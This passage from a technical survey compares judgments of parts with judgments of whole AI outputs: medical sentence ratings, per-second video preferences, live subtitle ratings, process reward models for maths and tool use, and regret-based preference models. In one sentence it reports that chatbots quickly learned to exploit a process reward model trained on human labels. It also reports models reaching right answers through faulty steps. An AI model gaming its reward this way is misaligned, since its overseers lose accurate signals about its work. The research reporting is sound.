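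That correlation is inflated because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate with the average of all six at √(3/6), or 0.71. To reach 0.8, the ratings of any two sentences in an answer would need to correlate at only about 0.12. The result also doesn't show that ratings of three sentences predict a physician's verdict on the whole answer, because it compares sentence ratings only with other sentence ratings.

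Judging three sentences from each answer may be enough to compare systems over hundreds of answers, but it is a poor way to check a single answer. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer gives a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

### Videos with a different winner every second

A video can be judged in short segments, and problems often appear in only some of them. A dancer may look natural for two seconds, briefly appear with a third arm, and then look natural again. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) collected preferences for each second of paired five-second videos and trained a video generator on them. In over 60% of the pairs, each video was preferred in at least one second.

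Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the generator itself, making it more likely than a frozen copy to produce the preferred video in each pair and less likely to produce the other. With one label for the whole clip, training minimises, in simplified notation,

−log σ(β × l × (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅))

Here l is 1 if annotators preferred video A and −1 if they preferred video B, d₁ to d₅ measure how far training has shifted the generator towards A rather than B in each second, and β is a constant. With a label for each second, the expression becomes

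−log σ(β × (l₁d₁ + l₂d₂ + l₃d₃ + l₄d₄ + l₅d₅))

Suppose video A is better in the first two seconds and video B in the last three, and annotators prefer B overall. A single label for the whole video pushes the generator towards B in all five seconds, including the two in which B was worse. Separate labels for each second push it towards A's opening and B's ending, and seconds in which the videos tie have no effect.

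Wu and colleagues tried to correct annotators' bias toward videos with little motion. Video generators make clean slow-motion clips easily but often distort limbs and objects when there is a lot of movement. When annotators compared two independently generated videos, they tended to choose the one with fewer visible faults, which was often the one with less movement. A generator trained on those choices produced less motion.

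They addressed this by making both videos in a pair from the same real video. They partly covered it with random noise in two different ways and had the generator clean up each version. The results shared the original's movement but differed in their details, so annotators could no longer choose the slower one. Labels for each second also became meaningful, because both videos showed the same action at the same time.

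The full method therefore changes both the pairs and the labels. Wu and colleagues also trained a generator on matched pairs with whole-clip labels, so the two effects can be separated. The scores below are for 128 prompts that call for difficult motion and come from VisionReward, an automatic judge trained on human preferences.

| Training pairs | Labels | Amount of motion | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Match to prompt |
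|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | None | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.770 |
| Independent | Whole clip | 0.535 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.867 |
| Matched | Whole clip | 0.652 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.843 |
| Matched | Majority of the seconds | 0.645 | 0.342 | 0.608 | 0.847 |
| Matched | Each second | 0.680 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.863 |

Matching the pairs restored most of the lost motion, accounting for 0.117 of the 0.145 difference between the standard method and the full one, or about 80%. On a second set of 419 prompts, the share was 87% by the same judge's scores and about 60% by a different automatic measure. The bias towards slow motion therefore came mostly from the pairs annotators were given to compare. People who judged whole clips favoured slow motion much less once both clips moved in the same way.

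Matched pairs lowered both visual quality and match to the prompt. Labels for each second recovered almost all of that loss and restored the rest of the motion. The experiment has no results for second-by-second labels on independent pairs, and such labels would make little sense when one video shows a jump while the other shows a landing.

The row for majority labels bears most directly on whether the judgments agree. Wu and colleagues reduced the per-second labels to a single majority winner for each pair, and the generator trained on those winners was almost identical to the one trained on annotators' whole-clip choices. They conclude that the benefit of per-second labels comes from keeping them separate during training, not simply from annotators judging short segments more carefully. The result also suggests that the majority winner reasonably approximates a person's overall preference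 in short, evenly matched videos. However, two sets of labels can disagree about many individual pairs and still produce similar generators.

When OpenAI's o3 judged pairs of full five-second videos, it matched people's whole-clip preferences 53% of the time, barely above chance. Its agreement rose to 71% when it compared the videos second by second and took the majority. Shorter clips may be easier for the model to process, so this does not show that people form their preferences second by second. In the medical study, by contrast, sentence-level instructions did not consistently bring GPT-4o's judgments closer to the physicians'.

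DenseDPO matched the standard method's quality with 10,000 labelled video pairs instead of 30,000. Annotators spent about as long on both sets, because they labelled every second of the 10,000 pairs but gave each of the 30,000 a single label. About 20,000 of the 30,000 whole-clip comparisons ended in ties, which are useless for this kind of training. Over 80% of the pairs labelled second by second had at least one second with a clear winner. For about the same effort, annotators produced a similar number of usable pairs with more information in each.

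Viewers who compared the finished videos also saw more motion in DenseDPO's than in the standard method's, and rated the two about equally on other qualities. In this case, training on preferences for parts of videos produced whole videos that people liked at least as well as the standard method's.

### Rating subtitles as they appear

Unlike the physicians, who could see the rest of the answer when they rated a sentence, viewers of live subtitles don't know what comes next. This makes their ratings the closest thing to running judgments in research on machine output. Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022), in *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, asked 32 Czech speakers to watch or listen to German recordings with machine-translated Czech subtitles that appeared as the speaker talked. Every five to ten seconds, or whenever their opinion changed,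 viewers pressed one of four buttons below the subtitles, from 0 ("I do not understand at all") to 3 ("Good").

The buttons recorded how satisfied viewers were at the time, so they resemble the sliding knob of the film studies more than a score for everything so far. After each recording, viewers answered factual questions about its content, roughly one for every 30 seconds, and some general questions about the subtitles. Javorský and colleagues knew when each factual answer came up in the recording, so they could compare a viewer's rating at that moment with whether the viewer had understood.

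The relationship depended on how much German the viewer knew. Among the 14 viewers with intermediate or better German, high ratings went with correct answers and low ratings with wrong or missing ones. Among the 10 beginners, ratings were related to correct and missing answers but not to wrong ones. Among the eight who knew no German, there was no clear relationship. Someone who cannot follow the speaker can tell whether a subtitle is readable, but not whether it is a fluent mistranslation. (The statistical tests treat all answers as independent although each viewer gave many, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest.)

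The same limit should apply to someone scoring a chatbot's answer paragraph by paragraph. Each score can only reflect what they can check at that point, which may be little more than how well the text reads if they don't know the subject.

Live viewers also took in less. Viewers who could reread a finished translation while answering the questions got 59% right, while those who saw the subtitles once, as they appeared, got 33% with the best layout. A judgment made while watching can therefore differ from a later judgment of the same text because the live viewer missed things, even if nothing later in the text changes the meaning of what came before.

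Javorský and colleagues also compared subtitle layouts, and here the same people gave both momentary ratings and a final one.

| Layouts compared | Final rating | Average rating while watching |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the video / below it | 2.50 / 2.20 | 1.33 / 1.64 |
| Below the video / over it | 2.00 / 2.59 | 1.47 / 1.42 |
| Two lines / five lines | 1.92 / 2.69 | 1.21 / 1.42 |
| Eighteen lines / five lines, audio only | 2.91 / 2.75 | 1.50 / 1.66 |
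| Plain / highlighted text, large window | 2.93 / 3.31 | 1.32 / 1.42 |

In three of the five comparisons, the final ratings favoured one layout and the ratings given along the way favoured the other, so a researcher choosing a layout would have chosen differently depending on which ratings they used. None of the differences is statistically significant, and each average comes from 6 to 24 viewings, so noise could easily explain the reversals.

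Agreement looks much better when researchers compare whole translation systems. IWSLT, an annual speech translation contest, adopted continuous rating. For its 2023 edition, Sperber and colleagues compared the average continuous ratings of five English-to-German systems with scores that professional translators gave to separate segments, and found a correlation of 0.95. Different people supplied the two sets of ratings, so shared errors cannot have inflated the correlation. But with only five systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 1.

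The translators read text without sound or video, so they could not have noticed delays. That might have lowered the correlation if some systems had been much slower than others, but the contest admitted only systems with an average delay of two seconds or less. In *MT Metrics Correlate with Human Ratings of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Macháček, Bojar and Dabre found a similar pattern in the 2022 contest, where continuous ratings correlated well with automatic scores designed for non-live translation. Averaged over many talks, then, momentary ratings seem to rank translation systems much as judgments of the finished text do, but these averages don't show whether the two agree about a single talk.

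### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked the same people to score a language model's answer as it grew and then score the complete answer. The physicians and the video annotators judged parts of finished outputs. The subtitle viewers judged an unfinished text, but they rated the current moment rather than all the text so far, and the translation had to follow the speaker. In a direct test, people would repeatedly judge everything written so far, in answers that can change direction.

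Such a test could use matched pairs, as the video study did. Researchers would prepare two endings for an answer of about six paragraphs. One might correct an error in the opening, and the other might build on it. Each rater would see one ending, chosen at random. Since raters wouldn't know which ending was coming, the two groups should judge the shared opening the same on average as they read it. If their average judgments of the opening differed after reading the endings, the endings would be the cause.

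Raters would see one paragraph at a time and answer "How good is the answer so far?" after each, then rate the finished answer. The last of these running judgments and the rating of the finished answer would cover the same text, so any difference between them would have to come from the question's wording or from noise.

Raters would then score each prefix again with the full text in view. This would separate the effect of new information from the effect of weighting. In the tenant's answer, the running judgment after two paragraphs was 2. If the rater raised it to 4 after reading the correction, the ending would have changed their view of the opening. If the rater kept it at 2 and still gave the whole answer a 7, the opening would still seem as bad but count for little in the overall score.

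Asking raters separately about correctness, relevance and completeness as they read would test the explanation from the medical study. If correctness can be judged one passage at a time, ratings of it should settle early and change only when a new paragraph contains an error or a correction. Ratings of relevance should change more as the purpose of earlier paragraphs becomes clear. Completeness should be almost impossible to judge before the end, because a warning that seems to be missing may appear in the next paragraph.

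The subtitle results suggest recruiting both people who know the subject and people who don't. If raters who cannot check the content base their running judgments on fluency, the two groups should differ most on well-written answers that contain mistakes.

Another group would rate only the finished answer, since scoring an answer before it is finished can change the final score. Both groups would need many raters per answer. Broukhim and colleagues found a single-rater reliability of 0.24 for written answers. At that reliability, using 20 raters per answer in each group instead of one would raise the ceiling on the correlation from 0.24 to about 0.86.

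## Reasoning steps and finished solutions

When a maths problem has a known answer, anyone can check whether a finished solution reaches it. Judging the individual steps is harder, partly because people can mean two different things when they call a step "good".

### Two meanings of a good step

Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 467, because there are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, and 66 numbers are multiples of both. A chatbot writes this solution:

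1. There are 323 multiples of 3.
2. There are 200 multiples of 5.
3. Together that makes 523, with some numbers counted twice.
4. There are 66 multiples of both, so the total is 523 − 66 = 457.
5. Checking step 1, 1,000 ÷ 3 is 333.3, so there are 333 multiples of 3 and the total is 467.

In one solution, step 1 is wrong, but step 5 corrects it and the final answer is right. Another solution starts by listing the numbers one at a time: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12. These numbers are all correct, but a chatbot that continues this way will probably make a mistake long before it reaches 1,000.

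Judged by step correctness, which is whether a step is itself valid, the list is the better opening. Prefix value can favour the other one:

prefix value = P(final answer is correct | the steps so far, and whoever continues them)

If the chatbot usually checks its work, a solution that starts with 323 has a good chance of ending at 467, while the list has almost none. These chances depend on who continues the solution. A patient mathematician could finish the list, and a chatbot that never checks its work would carry 323 through to the end. Step 1 is wrong in either case. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues the solution.

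Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use "process reward model" both for models that judge whether steps are correct and for models that predict success. People face the same ambiguity when they give a running judgment or choose between two fragments of behaviour. "How is it going so far?" can mean "Are there any mistakes yet?" or "Will this work out?"

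### How labelling instructions blend the two

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step that contained a major mistake in a model's solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators also saw the problem and a reference solution. The instructions defined such a step as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step".

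The first half of the definition describes step correctness. The second half is closer to prefix value because it concerns what can still happen, but it covers only whether success is possible, not how likely it is. By this definition, "323 multiples of 3" is a major mistake even though step 5 repairs it. Starting the list is not a major mistake, because finishing it would give 467.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected PRM800K, a much larger set of about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions to harder problems from the MATH collection. Labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and also made progress towards the solution. They marked it as neutral if it met every condition except making progress, and as negative otherwise.

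To be labelled positive, a step must therefore be valid and make some progress towards the answer. A negative label can mean either that the step was false or just that it was unwise. The list of multiples might be labelled neutral, or negative if the labeller thought it an unreasonable way to start.

Labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to steer them towards one method. In a small first phase, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution then continued from an acceptable one. These were running judgments, since the rest of the solution did not exist yet, though labellers knew what answer it should reach. Solutions in this phase often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the team generated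 whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

In one test, requiring steps to advance the solution made hardly any difference. Lightman and colleagues used a reward model trained on these labels to choose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time when they counted neutral steps as good and 77.4% when they counted them as bad, a difference of four problems.

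How well people agree about steps depends heavily on whether the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues collected their training labels on problems that the model usually got wrong. On these problems, pairs of annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the team had already removed annotators who often disagreed on the same solutions. For solutions with right answers, pairs agreed 87% of the time on whether all the steps were sound, but kappa was only 0.34.

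Kappa falls so far because most of these solutions looked sound to the annotators. If both annotators found fault equally often, the two figures imply that each faulted about 11% of the solutions, and that when one found fault, the other agreed only about four times in ten. Annotators know there is a mistake to find when the answer is wrong, but when it is right they have to decide whether an odd step is a mistake at all.

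### What training on step labels achieved

Uesato and colleagues trained some models only on whether the final answer was right and others to imitate worked solutions written by people, then compared the two. In some versions, a reward model then chose among 96 attempts at each problem. It was either an outcome reward model, trained on final answers, or a process reward model, trained on the annotators' step labels.

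| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

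Models trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained on worked solutions, but more of their correct answers came with faulty reasoning. In one problem, someone uses six face masks a day, and the task is to find how many they use in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got 12. Because 12 is correct, its training did not penalize the false statement.

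The rates of faulty steps are rough because annotators agreed so little about them. For the model in the top row, both annotators found a fault in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores matched human step labels 85% of the time and final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Using an outcome reward model to train the chatbot, instead of rewarding right answers directly, cut the rate of faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. Judgments of whole solutions can therefore teach a model to judge steps, at least in simple arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other fields.

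Lightman and colleagues found that training on step labels also led to more right answers. On 234 recent exam and competition questions in maths and science, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, their process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller, controlled comparison in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers and supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

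Their explanation is that step labels make credit assignment easier by showing where the mistake is. They also argue that the two studies are compatible, because a few step labels perform about as well as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

These results are dated, since today's models are far stronger than the ones in either study. Both studies left open how often right answers to harder problems come with faulty reasoning, and how to get step labels without paying people to write them. Later research took up both questions.

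### Right answers with faulty steps

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions, half of which had the right final answer.

| Problem set | Difficulty | Right-answer solutions | Those with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
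| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

On the hardest set, more than half of the solutions with correct final answers failed when judged by their steps.

These percentages come from solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models from 2024, so they are not error rates for today's models. Zheng and colleagues also chose their sample so that neither the strongest nor the weakest models dominated it, which means it doesn't reflect what a user of any one model would have seen.

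They also dropped about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five experts agreed on them. This may have lowered the rates, since faulty solutions caused more disagreement. In Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the error-free solutions in the final set, but on only 47.8% of the faulty ones. The experts could also mark a step as faulty for leaving out a necessary condition or justification, even if the step wasn't false.

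The rise with difficulty is more informative than any single figure, and it appeared for all twelve models. It may occur because a hard problem offers more chances to guess a pattern or skip a proof and still reach the right number.

The opposite mismatch, a wrong final answer with no step that the experts judged faulty, occurred in fewer than 1% of solutions, which Zheng and colleagues discarded. So if experts find no fault in the steps, the final answer is probably right, but a right answer to a hard problem is only weak evidence that the steps are sound.

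### Scoring a step by continuing from it

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with repeated trials. A model takes the steps so far, finishes the solution several times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. With eight attempts:

soft label = successes / 8

hard label = "correct" if there is at least one success, otherwise "incorrect"

Here is how two imaginary models might label three possible first steps for the problem about multiples of 3 and 5:

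| First step | Valid? | Strong model's successes | Weak model's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 333 multiples of 3 | Yes | 8 | 2 |
| There are 323 multiples of 3 | No | 6 | 0 |
| Listing them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The strong model usually corrects the false count, so the hard label for "323" is "correct". Both models fail to finish the list, so a valid step gets the label "incorrect". The weak model's soft label for the true count is only 0.25 because the model makes mistakes later. All of these labels are reasonable estimates of prefix value, and they become errors only when someone uses them as labels of step correctness.

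Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the experts' labels in ProcessBench. The Monte Carlo labels tended to place the first error too early when the model producing them was weak on the question, and too late when it could correct itself.

One of their remedies is to divide a step's score by the model's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If the weak model solves this problem from scratch 25% of the time, the true count scores 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, as it should. But the formula does little about self-correction, because if the strong model's success rate is 7 in 8, the false count still scores 0.75 / 0.875, or about 0.86.

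To account for self-correction, Xie and colleagues have a second language model read each successful continuation, and they stop counting it as a success if it explicitly corrects the step in question. This rule would exclude all six of the strong model's successes from "323". When a general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the rule raised agreement with the human labels in PRM800K from 61% to 71%.

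Using a bigger model is not a substitute for correcting the labels. Before any correction, labels from a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with human labels 63.1% of the time, slightly less than the 65.5% for a specialised maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. This makes sense if the aim is to judge whether each step is correct, because a model that recovers from bad steps more often is less useful for identifying them.

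Gadetsky and colleagues use neither labels nor known answers. They ask a language model how plausible it is that the first error lies at each position, consider several solutions together, and train a reward model to pick the most plausible positions. The reward model located first errors in ProcessBench up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging solutions one at a time. It was also more robust as a training reward than a process reward model trained on human labels, which the chatbots soon learned to exploit.

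### Finding errors and choosing answers

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels of prefix value and labels of step correctness produce different reward models. They work at Qwen, the Alibaba group that also built ProcessBench. They trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of step labels and tested each version on two tasks. The first was to choose the best of eight solutions, graded by final answer. The second was to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, scored by F1, which is low if a model misses errors or flags errors where there are none.

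| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers when choosing from eight | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, from an earlier project | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, despite being the fewest. For choosing answers, they did worse than either set of labels that Zhang and colleagues made themselves. The team calls the human labels the worst at this, but the older Monte Carlo labels did slightly worse.

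The two concepts explain why the order might reverse. The test of choosing from eight solutions counts any choice that ends at the right number as correct, and this is the outcome that prefix value predicts. A reward model that correctly marks down a solution for a faulty step may therefore lose a point on this test if the solution still reaches the right answer. Some of the reward models rarely detected such errors. Of the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers and faulty steps, the model trained on human labels found the error in 28.2%, and the one trained on the older Monte Carlo labels found it in 1.2%.

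The evidence that human labels are bad for choosing answers is much weaker than the evidence that they are good for finding errors. The gap between human labels and Qwen's own Monte Carlo labels averages one percentage point across seven sets of problems, and about two-thirds of it comes from a single set. All four models did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. PRM800K also contains another model's solutions to a narrower range of problems, so the source of the labels was not the only difference.

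A reward model can improve at one job without getting worse at the other. Zhang and colleagues later kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language model's judgments placed the error at the same step. A model of the same size trained on these solutions scored 67.6% at choosing and 73.5 at finding errors, better than all four models in the table on both jobs. Its larger training set may account for part of the improvement.

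The two kinds of score also call for different aggregation rules. If each number is the probability that one step is correct given the steps before it, multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, so three steps at 0.9 give 0.73. Prefix values are already forecasts of the ending. A solution whose prefix values run 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 has succeeded, and multiplying them to get 0.4 would punish it for having once looked doubtful. Zhang and colleagues accordingly found that the last score worked best for Monte Carlo models, while the product or the minimum worked best for models trained on judgments by people or by a language model. (They used these rules to choose among finished solutions; adding up step scores during training is a different matter.)

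### Tool use and other subjects

A chatbot that uses outside tools can recover from a bad step more easily than one doing a calculation. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks that require several tools in sequence, such as a web search, a weather record and a calculator. Annotators marked each step correct if it was "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer". Otherwise, they rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

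These are true running judgments, because annotators judged each step before the next one existed. But they also fixed every bad step, so nobody saw how the original attempt would have ended. The study cannot show whether early judgments would have matched a judgment of the finished attempt.

Nath and colleagues asked 16 language models to choose between a faulty step and its human correction. Models that were good at this also tended to get more final answers right, with a correlation of 0.63. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.86. The correlation is also between two abilities of a model, not two judgments of the same output.

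Nath and colleagues trained a process reward model on step labels from GPT-4o and used it to pick the best of 30 attempts at each task.

| Rule for combining step scores | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.3% |
| Mean | 25.7% |
| Minimum | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

In Lightman and colleagues' maths test, using the minimum of the step scores instead of their product changed the result by less than a point. In Nath and colleagues' test, scoring each attempt by its single best step gave more than twice the success rate of any other rule. They explain that the mean and the minimum lower an attempt's score for any wrong step, even if the attempt later recovers. The best-scoring step usually came late, so the maximum probably worked because it indicated whether the attempt had reached a promising position, much as the last score does for Monte Carlo models.

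The difference between the fields is understandable, because a false number in a calculation makes everything that depends on it wrong, while a useless web search does little harm and the model can try another. Using the maximum step score would be dangerous for tools that send money or delete files, because one excellent step would hide any number of harmful ones, but ToolComp's tools mostly look things up and process data.

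The error-finding skills that models learn in mathematics do not carry over well to other subjects. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels of the first error in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Both process reward models and general language models found errors much less reliably in these solutions than in mathematics. The reward models tended to miss errors, while the language models tended to report too many. People could still do the task, with all three annotators agreeing on 76.4% of the solutions in the final set. However, annotators who disagreed at first could read each other's reasons and change their minds, and the team discarded about 15% of the original solutions.

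### Labels after the first error

Most of these studies stop labeling at the first error or treat every step after it as wrong. Zheng and colleagues explain why with an example in which a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3. The algebra that follows may be valid and still give false results. Annotators might disagree about whether those later steps are correct, because they follow from the earlier ones but their results are false. Stopping at the first error avoids this disagreement and saves annotators time.

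The cost shows up when a solution repairs itself, as the five-step solution does:

| Step | Follows from what came before? | Uesato and colleagues' rule | PRM800K's main rule | Free of unrepaired errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 323 multiples of 3 | No | Incorrect | Negative | No |
| 2. 200 multiples of 5 | Yes | Incorrect | No label | No |
| 3. 523 with repeats | Yes | Incorrect | No label | No |
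| 4. 457 in total | Yes | Incorrect | No label | No |
| 5. Corrected to 467 | Yes | Incorrect | No label | Yes |

Step 5 is the most useful step in the solution, yet one rule labels it incorrect and the other gives it no label. A reward model trained on such labels never learns to reward checking and correcting. This matters more now than it did in 2022, because many models now routinely review their own work, which they seldom did then.

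Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, criticise the practice on these grounds and propose tracking whether an unrepaired error remains, as in the last column. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a solution that was valid until then, and that it repairs one that was not. If v is the probability that the solution is currently valid, then

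new v = old v × (1 − break) + (1 − old v) × repair

Suppose v is 0.1 before step 5, and the model gives the step a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8. The new value is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.82. A product of step scores could never rise like this, because multiplying it by a probability cannot increase it.

Gan and colleagues report that their model outperforms Qwen's 7-billion-parameter process reward model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search through partial solutions and 2.1% when training a chatbot. But their human labels come from PRM800K, where labelling ends at the first error, so its training data includes few if any human-labelled examples of a repair. The model must learn about repairs mainly from whether complete solutions end correctly. This risks reintroducing prefix value into its scores, since a solution can reach the right answer without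 fixing its mistake.

Human labels of repairs would address this. For every step, annotators could answer "Does this follow from what came before?" and "Is there still an uncorrected mistake?" The first and last columns of the table show what they would record. Researchers could then distinguish new errors from inherited ones and give credit for corrections. Labeling every step would take longer than stopping at the first error. Annotators might well disagree about when a mistake has been fixed, so a pilot study should measure their agreement before anyone collects these labels at scale.

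### Computer-checked proofs

In machine-checked proofs, judgments of the steps cannot conflict with judgments of the whole. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what the proof has already established. If every step passes and the last one completes the theorem, the theorem is proved. A single invalid step makes the checker reject the proof, so the lowest step score is the right score for the whole proof's validity.

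A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid without showing that the partial proof can be completed. For example, one way to prove that at least one of two statements is true is to prove the first. If only the second is true, the checker will still accept the choice to prove the first, but the proof can't be completed without going back. The checker also can't verify that the formal theorem captures what the mathematician meant to prove. A person has to judge that by reading the whole statement.

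## What people judge when shown a fragment of behaviour

A robot can do well during a short clip but end up in a bad position, just as a proof checker can accept a valid step that doesn't help complete the proof. The robot can also do badly and end up in a good position. A developer who learns a reward from people's comparisons of clips therefore has to assume how much weight they gave to what happened in the clip and how much to where it was leading.

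### Partial return and regret

Researchers usually assume, as Christiano and colleagues did about their clips, that people judge a fragment by adding up the reward inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and propose regret as an alternative. Regret measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

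Suppose a fragment has n moves, with rewards r₁ to rₙ. It starts in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ, where a state is the situation at one moment, such as a van's position on a map. V(s) is the value of a state, meaning the most reward anyone could still collect from there by acting perfectly. Then, if chance plays no part,

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

regret = V(s₀) − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ))

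The bracketed term is the highest total still possible after the fragment. Regret is zero if every move was the best available, and positive otherwise. V is similar to prefix value, but it assumes a perfect continuation regardless of who is in control.

Both models turn these scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, where σ is the same function as before:

Partial return model: P(A preferred to B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

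Regret model: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Imagine a van on a grid that loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination. From d moves away, the best it can do is lose d more points, so V is −d. Here are three fragments of two moves each:

| Fragment | Moves from destination, start to end | Partial return | V at start | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 4 | −2 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
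| B | 6 to 8 | −2 | −6 | −8 | 4 |
| C | 2 to 4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts an even split between any two of A, B and C. The regret model predicts that people will choose A over B with probability σ(4 − 0), or 0.98. It predicts the same for A over C because C started close to the destination and drove away, even though A and C both end four moves from it.

When chance is involved, the regret of a move is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average total reward from making move a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. Regret therefore doesn't depend on how lucky the outcome was. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it still has positive regret if tickets lose money on average.

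The two models agree when both fragments start in the same state, run until the task is over and involve no chance. Two finished answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so a developer can assume either model. The choice matters for clips, unfinished answers, and replies in the middle of a conversation, whose value includes what can still happen next.

### Which model fits people's choices

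Knox and colleagues taught people a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After playing the game, people compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments, most of them three moves long. They could prefer one fragment, call the two the same or say that they couldn't tell. The team excluded the "couldn't tell" answers.

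Of the 143 participants, the team excluded 58 who scored poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move fragment of driving, which gave nearly 30 million pairs, and sampled from these according to how the two fragments differed in partial return and in change of value. They deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the test is sensitive but can't show how often the models would disagree about ordinary clips. They added a smaller second batch purely to help the partial return model, and it included fragments in which the game ended early.

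They tested each model on choices held back from fitting and measured fit by the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. The last column below shows this loss as a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
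| Partial return, start value and end value with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fits better than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well, partly because no model can do better than 50% when a person answers "same". Allowing for some random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed 10% of answers were random, made no difference to any of the models.

With the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value of the end state and −0.53 for the value of the start state. Both would be 0 under the partial return model, and they would be 1 and −1 under the regret model. People therefore counted the value of the end state almost as much as the reward earned during the fragment, but subtracted only about half the value of the start state. At their fitted scale, these weights imply that about 78% of people would choose A over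 B in the grid example, and 67% would choose A over C.

In the game that produced this result, people knew the exact rewards and could see the destination. Someone judging three seconds of an unfamiliar robot's movement may have little idea where it is leading. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which will be less true where they lack expertise.

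### What a learner gets wrong with the other model

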